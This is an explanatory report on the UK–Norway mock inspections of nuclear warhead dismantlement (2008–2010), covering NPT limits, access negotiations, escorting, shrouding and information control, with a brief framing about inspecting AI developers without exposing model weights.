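# Managed access in nuclear warhead dismantlement exercises, and what it offers for inspecting AI facilities

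## Why inspectors could not look inside the warhead, and who rehearsed the alternative

Managed access is the practice of letting people without security clearance into a sensitive place under agreed procedures that limit what they see, carry, measure and record. From 2008 to 2010 the United Kingdom and Norway rehearsed it in three mock inspections to find out whether foreign inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. The party being inspected is called the host, and the inspectors check the host's declaration, its formal statement of what it has or will do. Outside checks on AI developers raise a related difficulty. Inspectors would want to check the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that constitute the model, and a visitor who got hold of the weights could copy them.

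### The warhead and its dismantlement

*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes a principle that most modern nuclear weapons share. A shell of high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, called the pit. The explosive goes off on all sides at once and crushes the pit, causing a nuclear explosion that sets off fusion in a second chamber alongside. Simpler weapons have no second chamber. Engineers call the nuclear material, the explosive and the other parts needed for the detonation the "physics package".

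The US Department of Energy defines dismantling a warhead as separating its high explosive from its nuclear material. At Pantex, the Texas plant that does this work for the United States, staff first strip away parts such as parachutes, tail fins and firing electronics and remove the physics package from the casing. In a separate cell, they take out the explosive, the second chamber and the pit. The work takes between five days and three weeks, depending partly on the type of warhead. Staff burn the explosive, but they put the pit whole into a steel container, which goes into storage. An inspector who arrives at the end therefore finds a closed container and has to decide whether its contents came from a real warhead and whether anything else left the building during the work.

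Letting the inspector watch would settle most of this, but the shapes and sizes of the parts, and sometimes the tools that hold them, would reveal the weapon's design. Radiation readings are not much safer. Cliff and colleagues report that British scientists who measured their own warheads in the early 2000s concluded that someone with the raw data might be able to work out design information.

The United States measured this trade-off in 1967, in an exercise called Field Test 34. American military officers acted as foreign inspectors at four nuclear plants and examined 72 objects, of which 40 were real weapons and 32 were fakes. Teams that could only look at the outside, weigh and measure told real from fake 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and this access exposed two classified features. Looking through open access doors and using a Geiger counter raised the score to 68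 per cent and the number of exposed features to four. Cameras and better radiation instruments raised them to 75 per cent and six features, and X-ray plates of the weapons to 80 per cent and 58 features. In this test, a little access made inspectors much more accurate, but the last five percentage points exposed 52 more classified features. The organisers had not tried to hide anything, however, so the test measured what inspectors could learn from an unprepared host. It did not show how much a host could conceal before the inspectors were back to guessing.

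### A treaty that pulls in two directions

Secrecy about warheads is also a matter of law for most states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and treats every other member as a non-nuclear-weapon state. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011) summarises Article I as forbidding the five to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II as forbidding the others to make or acquire them.

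Article VI, by contrast, obliges all parties, nuclear-armed or not, to negotiate in good faith on measures towards nuclear disarmament and on a wider treaty for general and complete disarmament "under strict and effective international control". Strictly read, the words about control apply only to the wider treaty. Norway and the United Kingdom nonetheless treat working verification as an important precondition for meeting the article's goals in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), and it is hard to see how a state could credibly disarm without it. Høibråten, a Norwegian defence scientist, described the alternative by asking his audience whether everyone should just trust the nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

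So outsiders have to do the checking, and most of the possible inspectors are not allowed to learn what a warhead looks like inside. Norway and the United Kingdom state that unrestricted access to warheads would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as well as expose national secrets. Hosts must protect information that could help someone build a bomb, and inspectors must take care not to pick it up. This is a harder problem than ordinary military secrecy, because a government can choose to reveal its own secrets but cannot exempt itself or visiting inspectors from Articles I and II of the treaty. Reistad, in *Disarmament Verification*, called the NPT "both stimulus and boundary" for the British and Norwegian work.

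Participants in the exercises thought inspection should not be left to the nuclear-weapon states alone, even though those states already know how warheads work, because other countries would be slow to accept a verdict that the armed states had reached among themselves. A Norwegian study group raised a similar concern about the existing measuring equipment. Government scientists in nuclear-weapon states had developed it largely out of public view, and the group warned that outsiders might distrust the results even if the equipment worked perfectly.

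### Where managed access came from

Managed access grew out of the Geneva negotiations for a treaty banning chemical weapons. The negotiators discussed challenge inspections, which one state demands because it doubts what another is doing at a particular site. According to *Disarmament policy*, an entry in Hansard, the British parliamentary record, the concept drew largely on a proposal the United Kingdom had tabled in 1986. The United Kingdom then ran trial inspections at military facilities to find out whether it could accept such inspections itself, and in June 1989 the minister William Waldegrave presented a paper on them in Geneva (Hansard 1989). The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) analysed the results for government sites. The aim was to show compliance "while at the same time protecting our legitimate national security interests" (Hansard 1990).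 A host in this position works out beforehand the least it must hide and negotiates over the rest. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* lists managed access among the rights and obligations of the parties to the treaty.

Warheads are harder to inspect than chemical plants. An inspector looking for nerve agent doesn't need to see inside a missile in the same building, so the host can cover the missile without hiding any relevant evidence. With a warhead, the host must hide the same object that the inspectors have come to verify. The British tested managed access in May 2002 with a mock inspection of the area where their Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) assembles and takes apart warheads. Cliff and colleagues report that the British found a "considerable operational impact" on the site but concluded that the host should accommodate such inspections wherever possible.

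Three other projects after Field Test 34 had worked on the same problem. In July 1989 American scientists, travelling privately and against their government's wishes, placed a radiation detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a live warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. They ran it for about 20 minutes and kept the full reading. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pursued the Trilateral Initiative, which developed a prototype information barrier that takes a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. The two governments ended the project without putting it into force. A 1997 US Department of Energy study found that inspectors could reach moderate confidence in a dismantlement without exchanging classified data, provided that the object was a genuine warhead to begin with, which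 was very difficult to establish. The study also found that watching the dismantlement directly, the most intrusive option, would require a formal agreement between Washington and Moscow to share classified information. A non-nuclear-weapon state cannot enter into such an agreement on warhead design, and none of these projects had paired a nuclear-weapon state with a non-nuclear one.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

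That pairing came about after the NPT's members met in 2005 to review the treaty and failed to agree on a final document. At the conference, the British government had presented the results of its verification research and offered to work with other countries. Norway accepted. Contacts began in late 2006, and the future partners met in early 2007 to decide whether they could exchange anything useful without classified material. They decided they could, and divided the work into two projects, one on managed access and one on a jointly designed information barrier.

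The British members were the Ministry of Defence and AWE. The Norwegian members were four laboratories: the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the seismic research centre NORSAR and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority. According to Høibråten, the Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs provided the funding. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a non-governmental organisation in London, took part as an independent observer. Its independence was limited, because it had helped to start the exchange and listed the British and Norwegian foreign ministries among its funders in 2010, although an American foundation paid for its report on the Initiative.

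The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) later took up the same question with many more states, beginning work in 2014. It tested its own procedures at Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022.

### Torland, Luvania and the Odin bomb

The planners wrote a treaty between two fictional countries. The Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining Odin bombs and invited the Republic of Luvania, a non-nuclear-weapon state, to verify the dismantlement of one. The Odin was nominally a 30-kiloton plutonium bomb designed to be dropped from an aircraft. Its pit was the treaty-accountable item, meaning the object counted and tracked under the treaty, and dismantlement would be complete once the pit was in monitored storage.

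Under the treaty's verification procedure, Luvania's inspectors visit twice. On the familiarisation visit they learn the site and negotiate what they may do later, and on the monitoring visit they carry out the agreed checks during the dismantlement. *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2010) says that any team in their place will ask for access to the item and the buildings, confirmation that the item is what the host says it is, and a chain of custody, meaning unbroken evidence that the item they follow from stage to stage is the same one. Torland, the host, wants to prove that it has kept its word while protecting its secrets. At the end, Luvania writes a report and Torland comments on it.

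The arrangement is one-sided because Luvania has no warheads and Torland gets no inspection in return. It is also modest in scope, and Høibråten says the partners began with one warhead out of many because they considered that the easiest task. Inspectors who follow one declared warhead can learn nothing about warheads the host has not declared, and the exercises did not try to address this gap.

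Since AWE's staff know real warhead designs and their Norwegian colleagues may not, the rehearsal itself could have leaked what it was meant to protect. The planners took several precautions:

- In the first two exercises the countries swapped roles. Norway played nuclear-armed Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania.
- Both of those exercises took place in Norway, away from any real weapons site.
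- The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that emits gamma rays, in place of plutonium.
- Torland's "atomic weapons laboratory" followed no actual plant. The planners assembled it from simple building blocks, such as a storage area or a dismantlement area, that any weapons complex might contain.

Besides preventing leaks, the swap made each side argue the other's case, which the planners counted as a benefit. It also made the exercise less realistic, because the people playing novice inspectors came from a country that builds warheads, and the hosts were guarding invented secrets. The British inspectors in 2009 may well have known better where to look than a team from a country without nuclear weapons would.

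Security was the other weakness. The Norwegian buildings were not high-security sites, and the UK-Norway Initiative, in *The United Kingdom* (2012), concedes that the teams had played security "only lightly". For the third exercise the partners therefore reversed the roles and moved to Britain. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, writes that they used a low-security building that was inside an AWE site but unconnected with real dismantlement, and asked AWE's security staff to treat it as part of a weapons complex. The planners also told the hosts to put security first and to help only when asked, which made the negotiations over access far more confrontational.

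| Exercise | Place | Host (Torland) | Inspectors (Luvania) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008, familiarisation visit | Mock weapons laboratory, Norway | Norway | United Kingdom | See the facilities and negotiate the scope of the later checks |
| June 2009, monitoring visit | The same mock laboratory, Norway | Norway | United Kingdom | Follow one Odin bomb through dismantlement to a monitored store; first field test of the joint information barrier |
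| December 2010, familiarisation visit | Low-security building on an AWE site, United Kingdom | United Kingdom | Norway | Find out how realistic security and safety rules affect an inspection; try out seals on a container |

Only the June 2009 visit followed an object from arrival to final storage. The December 2010 exercise, the one with realistic security, stopped at the first storage building after two days of play and a day of review, so the partners never tested a full dismantlement under the conditions of a real weapons site.

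## How access was negotiated with a cooperative host and with an uncooperative one

The two familiarisation visits started from the same documents, but the planners gave the hosts different instructions. In December 2008 the planners told both teams that the process was collaborative. In December 2010 they told the hosts to put security first, help only when asked, and act as if they had little experience of inspections. The inspectors got inside on both visits. They left the 2008 visit with a draft agreement covering the whole dismantlement, but in 2010 they could not tell how the one building they had entered fitted into the rest of the process.

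### The 2008 visit in Norway

*Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Norwegian hosts held a dry run the month before the visit and still had significant work to do after it. The visit was role-played from the moment the British inspectors left their hotel. The hosts drove them to the site, gave them access training and presentations, and began negotiating with them before the tour. The tour covered the explosives stores, the corridors, the receipt and dispatch area, the dismantlement area, the storage area and the repository. The two teams then resumed negotiations.

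The inspectors needed the tour to work out what to ask for, because it let them judge how many people they would need, where each should stand, which doors to seal, and where an instrument would be most useful. When negotiations resumed, the teams had to settle whether inspectors could seal a room or a whole building, who would apply the seals and who would break them, and which steps of the work inspectors could watch.

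The British team had met several times at home and arrived with a clear plan. Its leader wanted to trace each product's route through the site, find the weak points in the chain of custody and propose a seal, an inspection or a measurement for each. The inspectors also wanted two lines of defence everywhere, so that if one failed they could use the other to investigate and recover. They often broke off to discuss among themselves what they had learned.

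The inspectors from Luvania put pressure on their hosts in Torland early. According to Cliff and colleagues, they announced that Luvania would accept only a plan that could stand up to international scrutiny, and that success depended on how far Torland cooperated. They also reminded the hosts that Torland had invited them. Mykkeltveit reports that the invitation and the one-sided agreement put Torland in a slightly weaker position, since the inspectors could ask for a great deal without fearing that Torland would one day demand the same of them.

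The Norwegian hosts negotiated cautiously. They answered questions with presentations, tried to learn the British position before revealing their own, and referred difficult points to a higher authority. Above all, they agreed to things "in principle", which let them back out if a disagreement arose later.

The Norwegian hosts' rule was to grant access unless someone could give a security or proliferation reason against it. Their head of security bitterly opposed this and wanted the British to argue for each piece of information they requested. The other Norwegians also complained that the British were pushing for more access just to "probe the limits of the envelope".

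Real inspection agreements have tended to follow the head of security's approach. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, sum up the principle behind inspection protocols as "everything not explicitly allowed is banned". The choice of rule determines which side an oversight hurts. Under this one, the inspectors must justify each request, so they have to think of every check they will need. If the host had to justify each refusal instead, it would have to think of every secret in advance.

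### The request to measure the bare weapon

The inspectors asked to use the information barrier on the Odin bomb outside its container. They argued, soundly, that a reading through a closed container could come from some other object inside it, so a reading from the bare bomb would strengthen the chain of custody. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors did admit that they had asked partly to get more time to look at the weapon's shape and outer casing.

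Inspectors can make the same request for an honest technical reason or in an attempt to see more, and a host cannot tell which by examining the technical argument. The information barrier would have kept the radiation data from the inspectors, but it could not have stopped them from looking at the bomb during the measurement. The British participants, who knew how staff at a real weapons establishment think, told Cliff and colleagues that a real host would decide such requests case by case and would probably refuse them.

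However, Mykkeltveit reports that in June 2009 the hosts let a limited number of inspectors see the outer casing before dismantlement began. They evidently did not consider its appearance a secret to be kept in all circumstances, and they may have refused in December as much because they distrusted the request as because the object was sensitive.

### The Framework Monitoring Agreement and its gaps

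By the end of the 2008 visit the teams had agreed, again in principle, how inspectors would keep a chain of custody from the warhead's arrival to the storage of the pit, including every move between buildings. They took the most care over the steps the inspectors could not watch, when staff would remove the physics package from the bomb casing and then dismantle the package. The inspectors got a room on the site where they could work without the hosts. Each side promised to share its information early enough for both to accept the equipment before anyone used it.

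The hosts set their own conditions. They would cancel the whole team's visit if any inspector failed to hand over a forbidden item, and an inspector who left partway through could not rejoin the others. A small working group from both sides wrote all this up as a draft "Framework Monitoring Agreement", which the other players commented on and the two imaginary governments would then approve. Reistad and colleagues say the information barrier did much to make agreement possible, presumably because inspectors who expected an instrument to check the contents could more easily accept not seeing them.

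Both teams believed they had settled most issues, but many details still needed agreement before any monitoring could start. These included floor plans, photographs of inspectors inside the buildings, physical measurements of the weapon, serial numbers, and the surfaces that seals would have to stick to. The two visits were only six months apart, which left no time to play another round of negotiations. The planners therefore held a meeting outside the game, asked the British players what information was missing, and supplied it as minutes from a fictional workshop.

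This fix worked badly. Many British players admitted that they had not read the minutes, and some Norwegians found it hard to absorb a document they had not helped write. During the monitoring visit, the teams still misunderstood one of the main terms. The plan said that host staff would take the measurements under the inspectors' supervision, but Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors took them all. Cliff and colleagues suggest that future exercises include a second negotiating visit, played in character, so that the people who carry out the agreement also finish writing it.

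Bargaining power shifted from the inspectors to the hosts between December 2008 and June 2009. In December, the hosts had to show that they were cooperating. By June, British participants felt, attention had turned to whether the inspectors could carry out the checks they had negotiated, and the inspectors knew that other countries would examine their conclusions. The inspectors kept asking for activities beyond the agreed scope. The hosts had conceded points freely where no secret was at stake, but they now became firmer.

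The agreement itself helps to explain the change. Before the teams had a text, the hosts had to explain any gap in the access they offered, but afterwards an inspector who wanted more was asking to depart from what had been agreed. Inspectors in this position have the most leverage at the start, when they know least about the site. Each extra familiarisation visit before the final text lets them use what they have learned while they can still negotiate. This is a stronger reason for holding several visits than the need to tidy up the wording.

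### Day one in 2010: negotiating with a reactive host

The British hosts came from AWE and the Ministry of Defence. The Norwegian inspectors had experience inspecting for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, working in national nuclear safeguards, and playing the hosts in 2008 and 2009. The planners would count the exercise as a success if it fully explored how security affects an inspection, even if the inspectors went home dissatisfied.

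The inspection covered a single "storage/receipt facility" at the start of the dismantlement process. The inspectors arrived with procedural documents, a health and safety plan and an outline of their report. They expected a detailed briefing, full access to the relevant areas, and floor plans that would help them look for diversion routes, or ways to remove nuclear material from the process unseen. They received little of this, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's account.

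| What the inspectors wanted | The hosts' answer | The hosts' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and floor plans | No | The layout was part of the site's physical security |
| A satellite (GPS) reading to confirm the location | No | Nobody could take GPS readings on the site, including host staff |
| Details of transport, including vehicles and timetable | No, and no watching of transport either | Physical security during transport was particularly sensitive |
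| Construction of the weapon container | No | The container was part of the weapon's physical protection |
| Measurements of dimensions | Only under tight control | They could reveal the size of the building and the container |
| Background radiation readings | Left to later joint technical work | They might reveal what went on in the building |
| More about the Odin's design | Nothing beyond the declaration | Article I of the NPT forbade it |

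The teams also discovered that they had understood the purpose of the storage/receipt facility differently. The hosts had set it aside for inspections and would bring an Odin bomb there, already in its container, when the process began. The inspectors had supposed it was a long-term store, which the documents had not ruled out. The hosts would not say where the long-term store was or what it looked like, so the inspectors could not trace a bomb back to it.

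The hosts did make some concessions. They welcomed the inspectors' documents, discussed the safety plan, and agreed that future radiation measurements would need an information barrier. They insisted on supplying and operating all equipment so that the inspectors couldn't take covert measurements, but let them choose seals at random and take some away for testing.

The hosts' main restriction was to admit only four inspectors at once, for at most 75 minutes, because of the building's explosive and radiological safety rules. They offered two visits so that the whole team could see the building. They explained that they would supervise the use of notepads, but mentioned other controls only briefly.

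### Day two: 75 minutes in the "facility"

The level of security surprised the inspectors. They went through identity checks and searches at the protected area, then further checks at the high-security area. At the building, they had to pass a "change barrier", where visitors put on protective clothing on the way in and took it off on the way out. Inside, they had to keep to marked walkways, away from the walls and the container, although the hosts let one inspector approach to check the seals.

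The teams then found that they had agreed on 75 minutes in the "facility" without agreeing on what the word meant. The inspectors took it to mean the room that held the container, while the hosts meant the whole building, including the change barrier, so changing clothes used up a significant part of the visit. Splitting the inspectors between buildings also made it hard for them to talk to each other and coordinate their work.

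The UK-Norway Initiative concludes that the inspectors met their overall objectives but had less confidence in the results than in those of the earlier exercises. They had entered the building, seen the container and tried out the seals. They could not identify possible diversion routes, because they had no plans of the building and could not explore it or look into the adjoining areas. Since they did not know how the container was built, they could not judge how easily someone might defeat a seal on it. They knew too little about the room to say whether the hosts could fake a radiation measurement there.

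"Objectives met" is a generous verdict. One of the inspectors' tasks was to consider a strategy for future monitoring, and they did discuss one, but five years later Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that the inspectors had left with an incomplete overview and had not developed a suitable inspection strategy. Høibråten, on the Norwegian side, concluded more hopefully that foreign inspectors should be able to enter a high-security facility under rigorous and elaborate procedures. The exercise supports this, but it gives much less reason to think that inspectors who enter on such terms will learn enough to reach a conclusion.

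### How much of the difference came from cooperation

The partners took the comparison as evidence that a cooperative host, who offers help unasked, makes inspections easier and raises confidence. That is plausible, but the exercises cannot show how large the effect is. The planners ran each version only once, and between 2008 and 2010 they also changed the site, the nationality of both teams, the security regime and the number of buildings on the tour. The 2010 hosts were also instructed to act inexperienced as well as cautious, which may have caused some of the confusion.

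A cooperative host would also have refused some of these requests. The NPT ruled out any discussion of bomb design, and the cooperative Norwegians had refused to let the bare weapon be measured. Four of the refusals in the table, however, concerned secrets that a government is free to share: maps, GPS readings, transport details and the construction of the container. The hosts said these all related to protection against theft or attack.

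Norway and the United Kingdom made the same distinction in 2015, when they advised states to ask why each piece of "classified" or "sensitive" information is secret. Two states could agree to exchange details of a site's physical protection and keep them from the public, and the host could then change its guarding arrangements to make up for the disclosure. This would take money and effort, but those details would have given the 2010 inspectors much of what they needed to look for diversion routes, without revealing anything about how a bomb works.

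A more serious difficulty with treating cooperation as a source of confidence is that a cheat can cooperate too. The British inspectors knew that a host might give way on small issues to draw attention from larger ones. Cliff and colleagues also note that a host can use the appearance of cooperation to shorten the inspectors' stay. Yet nobody in the Norwegian exercises attempted evasion, unlike in the American test of 1967, which used fake weapons. The inspectors reported high confidence in a host who was honest by design, and the exercises do not show whether they would have had the same confidence in a courteous but dishonest one.

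Inspectors should therefore give more weight to cooperation that would be hard to fake. A cheating host who provides a floor plan risks being caught when inspectors compare it with the actual walls, but can be polite and answer promptly without that risk.

### Safety rules as a limit and as an excuse

Høibråten lists health and safety among the main lessons for hosts and says it often limited what the inspectors could do. Weapons laboratories hold explosives and radioactive material, and a host cannot suspend its safety rules for visitors. The cap of four people in 2010 had a real basis in explosives and fire regulations. The inspectors still found the safety regime more intrusive than they had expected.

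The same rules also served the hosts' security. The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledges that the hosts limited the number of inspectors and the length of visits partly because a small group on a short visit is easier to watch. The change barrier met a safety requirement and also gave the hosts extra assurance about what the inspectors carried. Cliff and colleagues warn that a cynical host could go further and use health and safety to keep inspectors out of sensitive areas.

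During a visit, inspectors cannot easily tell a safety rule made in good faith from a pretext, and a limit on the number of people near explosives is hard to dispute. Høibråten recommends that hosts brief inspectors fully on safety well in advance. Inspectors who know beforehand that only four of them may enter can negotiate for more visits, and the host will find it harder to invent a rule on the day. A restriction is also more believable if it binds the host's own staff, as the ban on GPS readings did.

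### Harmless answers that add up to a secret

A host who considers each request separately can give away a secret without answering any question that is sensitive by itself. For example, a container's outside dimensions may reveal little by themselves, but someone who also knows the thickness of its walls and padding can work out the largest object that would fit inside. If they also know the wall material and have a radiation reading taken outside, they can estimate the strength of the source inside. Høibråten and other participants called this the aggregation of information. It helps explain why the 2010 hosts were so nervous when the inspectors asked about dimensions, container construction and background radiation.

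The fear was reasonable, because competent inspectors combine answers. Reistad and colleagues list "stitch together information" among the British team's objectives in 2008. The inspectors needed to do this to understand the dismantlement process, but it could also have revealed things the hosts meant to hide.

Mykkeltveit suggests that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has collected them all and can judge what the answers would reveal together. The phrase "in principle", which the 2008 hosts used often, can therefore serve a legitimate purpose as well as giving the host a way out. However, inspectors cannot plan around access that the host may still withdraw, and they cannot tell whether it is hesitating because of a genuine review or to keep its options open.

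Former negotiators who contributed to the 2026 Vienna report recommend identifying each side's red lines early. Mayhew and colleagues add that negotiators should distinguish between information they need, information that would merely be useful, and information the other side will never release. A host worried about what separate disclosures could reveal in combination cannot fully follow this advice at the outset, because some of its red lines depend on the whole set of requests. Inspectors can reduce this problem by submitting the whole set before the visit, with the essential items marked. If they keep making new requests, as the British did in 2009, the host must repeat its review each time and has good reason to become less generous.

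### Words that both sides understood differently

The disagreement over "facility" came from ordinary carelessness. The documents used the term for a building, and nobody had checked whether both teams drew its boundary in the same place. A floor plan would have settled the matter, but the hosts could not show one. Vague words are more dangerous under secrecy because people lack the pictures and background details they normally use to work out what a speaker means. Andreas Persbo of VERTIC had warned after the 2008 visit that unclear language leads to uncertainty, with "no exceptions".

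Diplomats sometimes use "constructive ambiguity", deliberately choosing a phrase that opposing parties can each accept and interpret in their own way. Mayhew and colleagues consider this risky but sometimes very effective, provided that both sides strongly want an agreement and the disputed point is a side issue. Side issues can be hard to recognise, as in the 2010 visit, when the meaning of "facility" looked like a matter of drafting but ended up determining how long the inspectors spent with the container.

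Governments can leave some phrases in a treaty open to argue about later, but an inspection procedure must specify what a guard and an inspector do at a particular door. Høibråten therefore advises hosts to resolve issues in the negotiating room and keep the time inside the building for inspection.

### Why the partners came to prefer agreed procedures

In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom recommended building managed access into a facility's standard way of working rather than arranging each visit as it comes. They argued that a host who improvises will be extremely cautious, because nobody has had time to work out what is safe to show, and will impose heavy restrictions that leave the inspectors more confused. The host can draft general plans before it has a treaty partner, but it can settle specific procedures only with that partner, after substantial discussion and probably several visits.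 Domestic regulators must also approve the changes, which could take a long time.

The two exercises are a good argument for this approach. The same treaty papers governed both a helpful host and an obstructive one, so the papers evidently left a great deal to the host's discretion. An agreement that works only while the host is cooperative offers little protection if a government changes or a new head of security arrives. Norway and the United Kingdom accept that a proactive host is an advantage, but conclude that only agreed and unambiguous procedures can reduce the risk of either party changing its behaviour.

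Written procedures also have weaknesses. The teams in Norway had a negotiated agreement but still disagreed in practice about who should take the measurements. Unexpected problems can also arise at operational sites, and the 2015 paper acknowledges that the parties may need to exchange further information on the spot. Earlier arms treaties dealt with such problems through standing commissions. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the 2019 collapse of the US–Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly to the parties' failure to make full use of their commission. They advise raising compliance concerns early and, where possible, in confidence. A disagreement over the length of a visit is far smaller, but someone still needs the authority to settle it before time runs out.

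The choice between goodwill and rules also bears on an old dispute about trust. Persbo concluded in 2009 that there can be no verification without trust, while Mayhew and colleagues maintain in their Vienna report that states verify because they do not trust each other, and that trust may come later. The two claims are compatible because Persbo meant trust in the verification system, which both inspectors and hosts need, whereas Mayhew and colleagues meant trust in the other government. The 2010 inspectors could have managed without much faith in their hosts if they had known what they would see, how long they would have and who would operate the instruments, but they learned most of this only after they arrived.

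## Shrouding, escorts and other limits on what inspectors saw

The British inspectors returned to the mock weapons laboratory in June 2009 to follow one Odin bomb through several days of dismantlement. The Norwegian hosts had to let them carry out the agreed checks without revealing anything about the bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom list the methods the hosts used: identity checks, security briefings, a change of clothing, a metal detector, escorts and guards, exclusion zones, shrouding (covering objects or parts of a building so that inspectors cannot see them), and control over equipment, measurements and documents. Escorting broke down because the hosts had too few people. Shrouding hid the dismantlement tools, but the inspectors could not tell what else might be under the covers.

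### An inspector's day

The hosts began checking the inspectors before they arrived, by asking each for a short curriculum vitae. Each day started with both teams meeting in the inspector station, which the hosts had set aside for the British team in a low-security part of the site. They went over the buildings they would use, the dismantlement work planned and the checks the inspectors would make.

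An inspector then went to the control point at the edge of the high-security area, where host staff checked the inspector's proof of identity against details sent in advance. The inspector handed over any phone, watch or other forbidden item, notionally changed into clothes supplied by the hosts (the players agreed to treat this as done), and was searched with a metal detector. Just before entry, the hosts gave the inspector a numbered notepad and a pen.

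Inside, escorts and guards stayed with the inspectors, markings showed where they could not go, and shrouds covered whatever the hosts considered sensitive. All the instruments belonged to the hosts. Before leaving the area, the inspectors gave back their notepads and pens, and the hosts checked the notes for sensitive information. The inspectors could then return to the station to analyse the day's results and work on the report.

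Norway and the United Kingdom explain the purpose of most of these controls but say less about how each one hindered the inspectors, though much of this can be inferred from the rules themselves.

| Control | Leak it was meant to prevent | Cost to the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Background and identity checks | An unsuitable person, or a substitute, gets inside | The team must name its members early and cannot easily replace one |
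| Security briefings | Inspectors break a rule they did not know about | Time, although inspectors could also use the briefings to ask questions and settle disputes |
| Surrender of phones and watches, change of clothes, metal detector | Someone carries in a hidden recorder or sensor | Time at every entry, and one forgotten item could end the visit for the whole team |
| Escorts and guards | Inspectors wander off or do things the teams had not agreed | Inspectors can work only as fast as the hosts can supply escorts |
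| Exclusion zones | Inspectors get close enough to study something sensitive | Parts of the building go unexamined |
| Shrouds | The shape of an object gives away design information | Inspectors cannot see what else is under the cover |
| Host-supplied equipment, with host staff taking the measurements | An instrument records more than the agreed reading | Inspectors depend on instruments that a cheating host could have altered |
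| Numbered notepads and host control of data | Sketches, dimensions or raw readings leave the area | The hosts read the inspectors' notes and can hold back evidence |

Together, the controls on equipment and records have the most serious effect, because an inspector who gives up every personal device and uses the hosts' instruments, pen and paper has no independent record of what happened inside. The inspectors therefore needed somewhere to examine the evidence for themselves.

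### The inspector station and what could reach it

The hosts imposed few restrictions at the station, where the inspectors could negotiate, review documents, write reports and analyse data on their own equipment. A host has much less reason to worry about a laptop in a room that contains no secrets. Cliff and colleagues add that the team could store its material there securely. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that such a station was very important and would need to be outside all of the host's sensitive buildings.

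The inspectors used the station, for example, to compare photographs of the seals they had placed on doors and containers. They brought their own software, which gave them more confidence in the comparison, but the photographs themselves could still have been doctored because the hosts supplied all the equipment for the secure area. The teams only pretended to examine and approve that equipment, so the exercise doesn't show how long real checks would take or whether they would catch a hidden alteration.

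Everything that moved between the secure area and the station needed the hosts' approval. The two teams documented the inspection together and held the measurement data jointly until Torland released it for use in the station. Joint custody prevented the inspectors from taking away sensitive readings and the hosts from secretly changing inconvenient ones. But Torland still decided what to release, and a host with that power could leave a gap in the inspectors' evidence by withholding a measurement.

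Norway and the United Kingdom expected a real host to approve the transfer of handwritten notes on the host's paper, or a photograph of a seal, but probably not computers, electronic equipment or complicated data files. This is likely because a security officer can read a page of notes in a few minutes, but may not be able to tell what someone could extract from a large file. The two governments therefore advised inspectors to consider these transfers when designing their checks. A method that produces a short written result or a simple picture is more likely to be usable than one that needs a full set of raw data, even if the raw data would be more convincing.

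The British hosts in 2010 went a little further in controlling notes. They kept the notepads and gave the inspectors photocopies of the pages the hosts had cleared. But an inspector who had seen the shape of a component could still draw it later from memory, so the hosts had to rely on escorts, exclusion zones and shrouds to control what inspectors saw.

### Why escorting failed

The hosts planned to escort inspectors closely during the 2008 visit. Reistad and colleagues also list "controlled opportunities to question facility staff" among the hosts' aims, since an employee can reveal a secret in conversation as easily as an uncovered object can. Close escorting takes many people, however. After the visit, Reistad and colleagues described the process as intrusive, resource-intensive and challenging for both facility and security staff.

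In June 2009 the hosts did not have enough people. Guards and facility staff shared the escorting, but the facility staff also had to help with the inspection, and some were confused about their responsibilities. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised.

Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge only these lapses in supervision. Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors took every measurement, although the plan reserved that task for host staff. They conclude that Torland "lost control over a major aspect of the verification process". Both accounts can be true, since the inspectors could have operated every instrument while escorts watched them only part of the time.

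The inspectors used the hosts' own instruments, which made a hidden sensor unlikely. But even with an ordinary radiation counter, an inspector who takes readings at several points around a closed container can tell roughly where the source is, and at a real weapons plant that location might be design information.

After the visit, Torland said it was satisfied that the inspection had not compromised its national security. The hosts could not have been certain of this, because they had not watched everything the inspectors did. Norway and the United Kingdom report that both teams were highly confident they had met their obligations, but also refer to "obvious weaknesses" in the hosts' security arrangements. The hosts were probably confident in large part because they trusted the British players, and such trust would be a poor substitute for supervision in a real inspection.

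Unsupervised measurements could also hurt the inspectors. If a reading suggested that something was wrong, a host who had not witnessed it could claim that the inspector had misused the instrument. The hosts want to avoid such a dispute too, because they share responsibility for showing that the checks were thorough and do not want to be unfairly accused of obstruction or cheating.

Cliff and colleagues report another lapse, in which an employee whom nobody had briefed about the exercise pulled on a door that the inspectors had sealed. Notional camera footage gave the inspectors an innocent explanation for the disturbed seal. Without it, they would have had to consider whether someone had tried to remove nuclear material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* draws a similar lesson from a US–UK exercise held in 2010 and 2011, in which the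 participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt.

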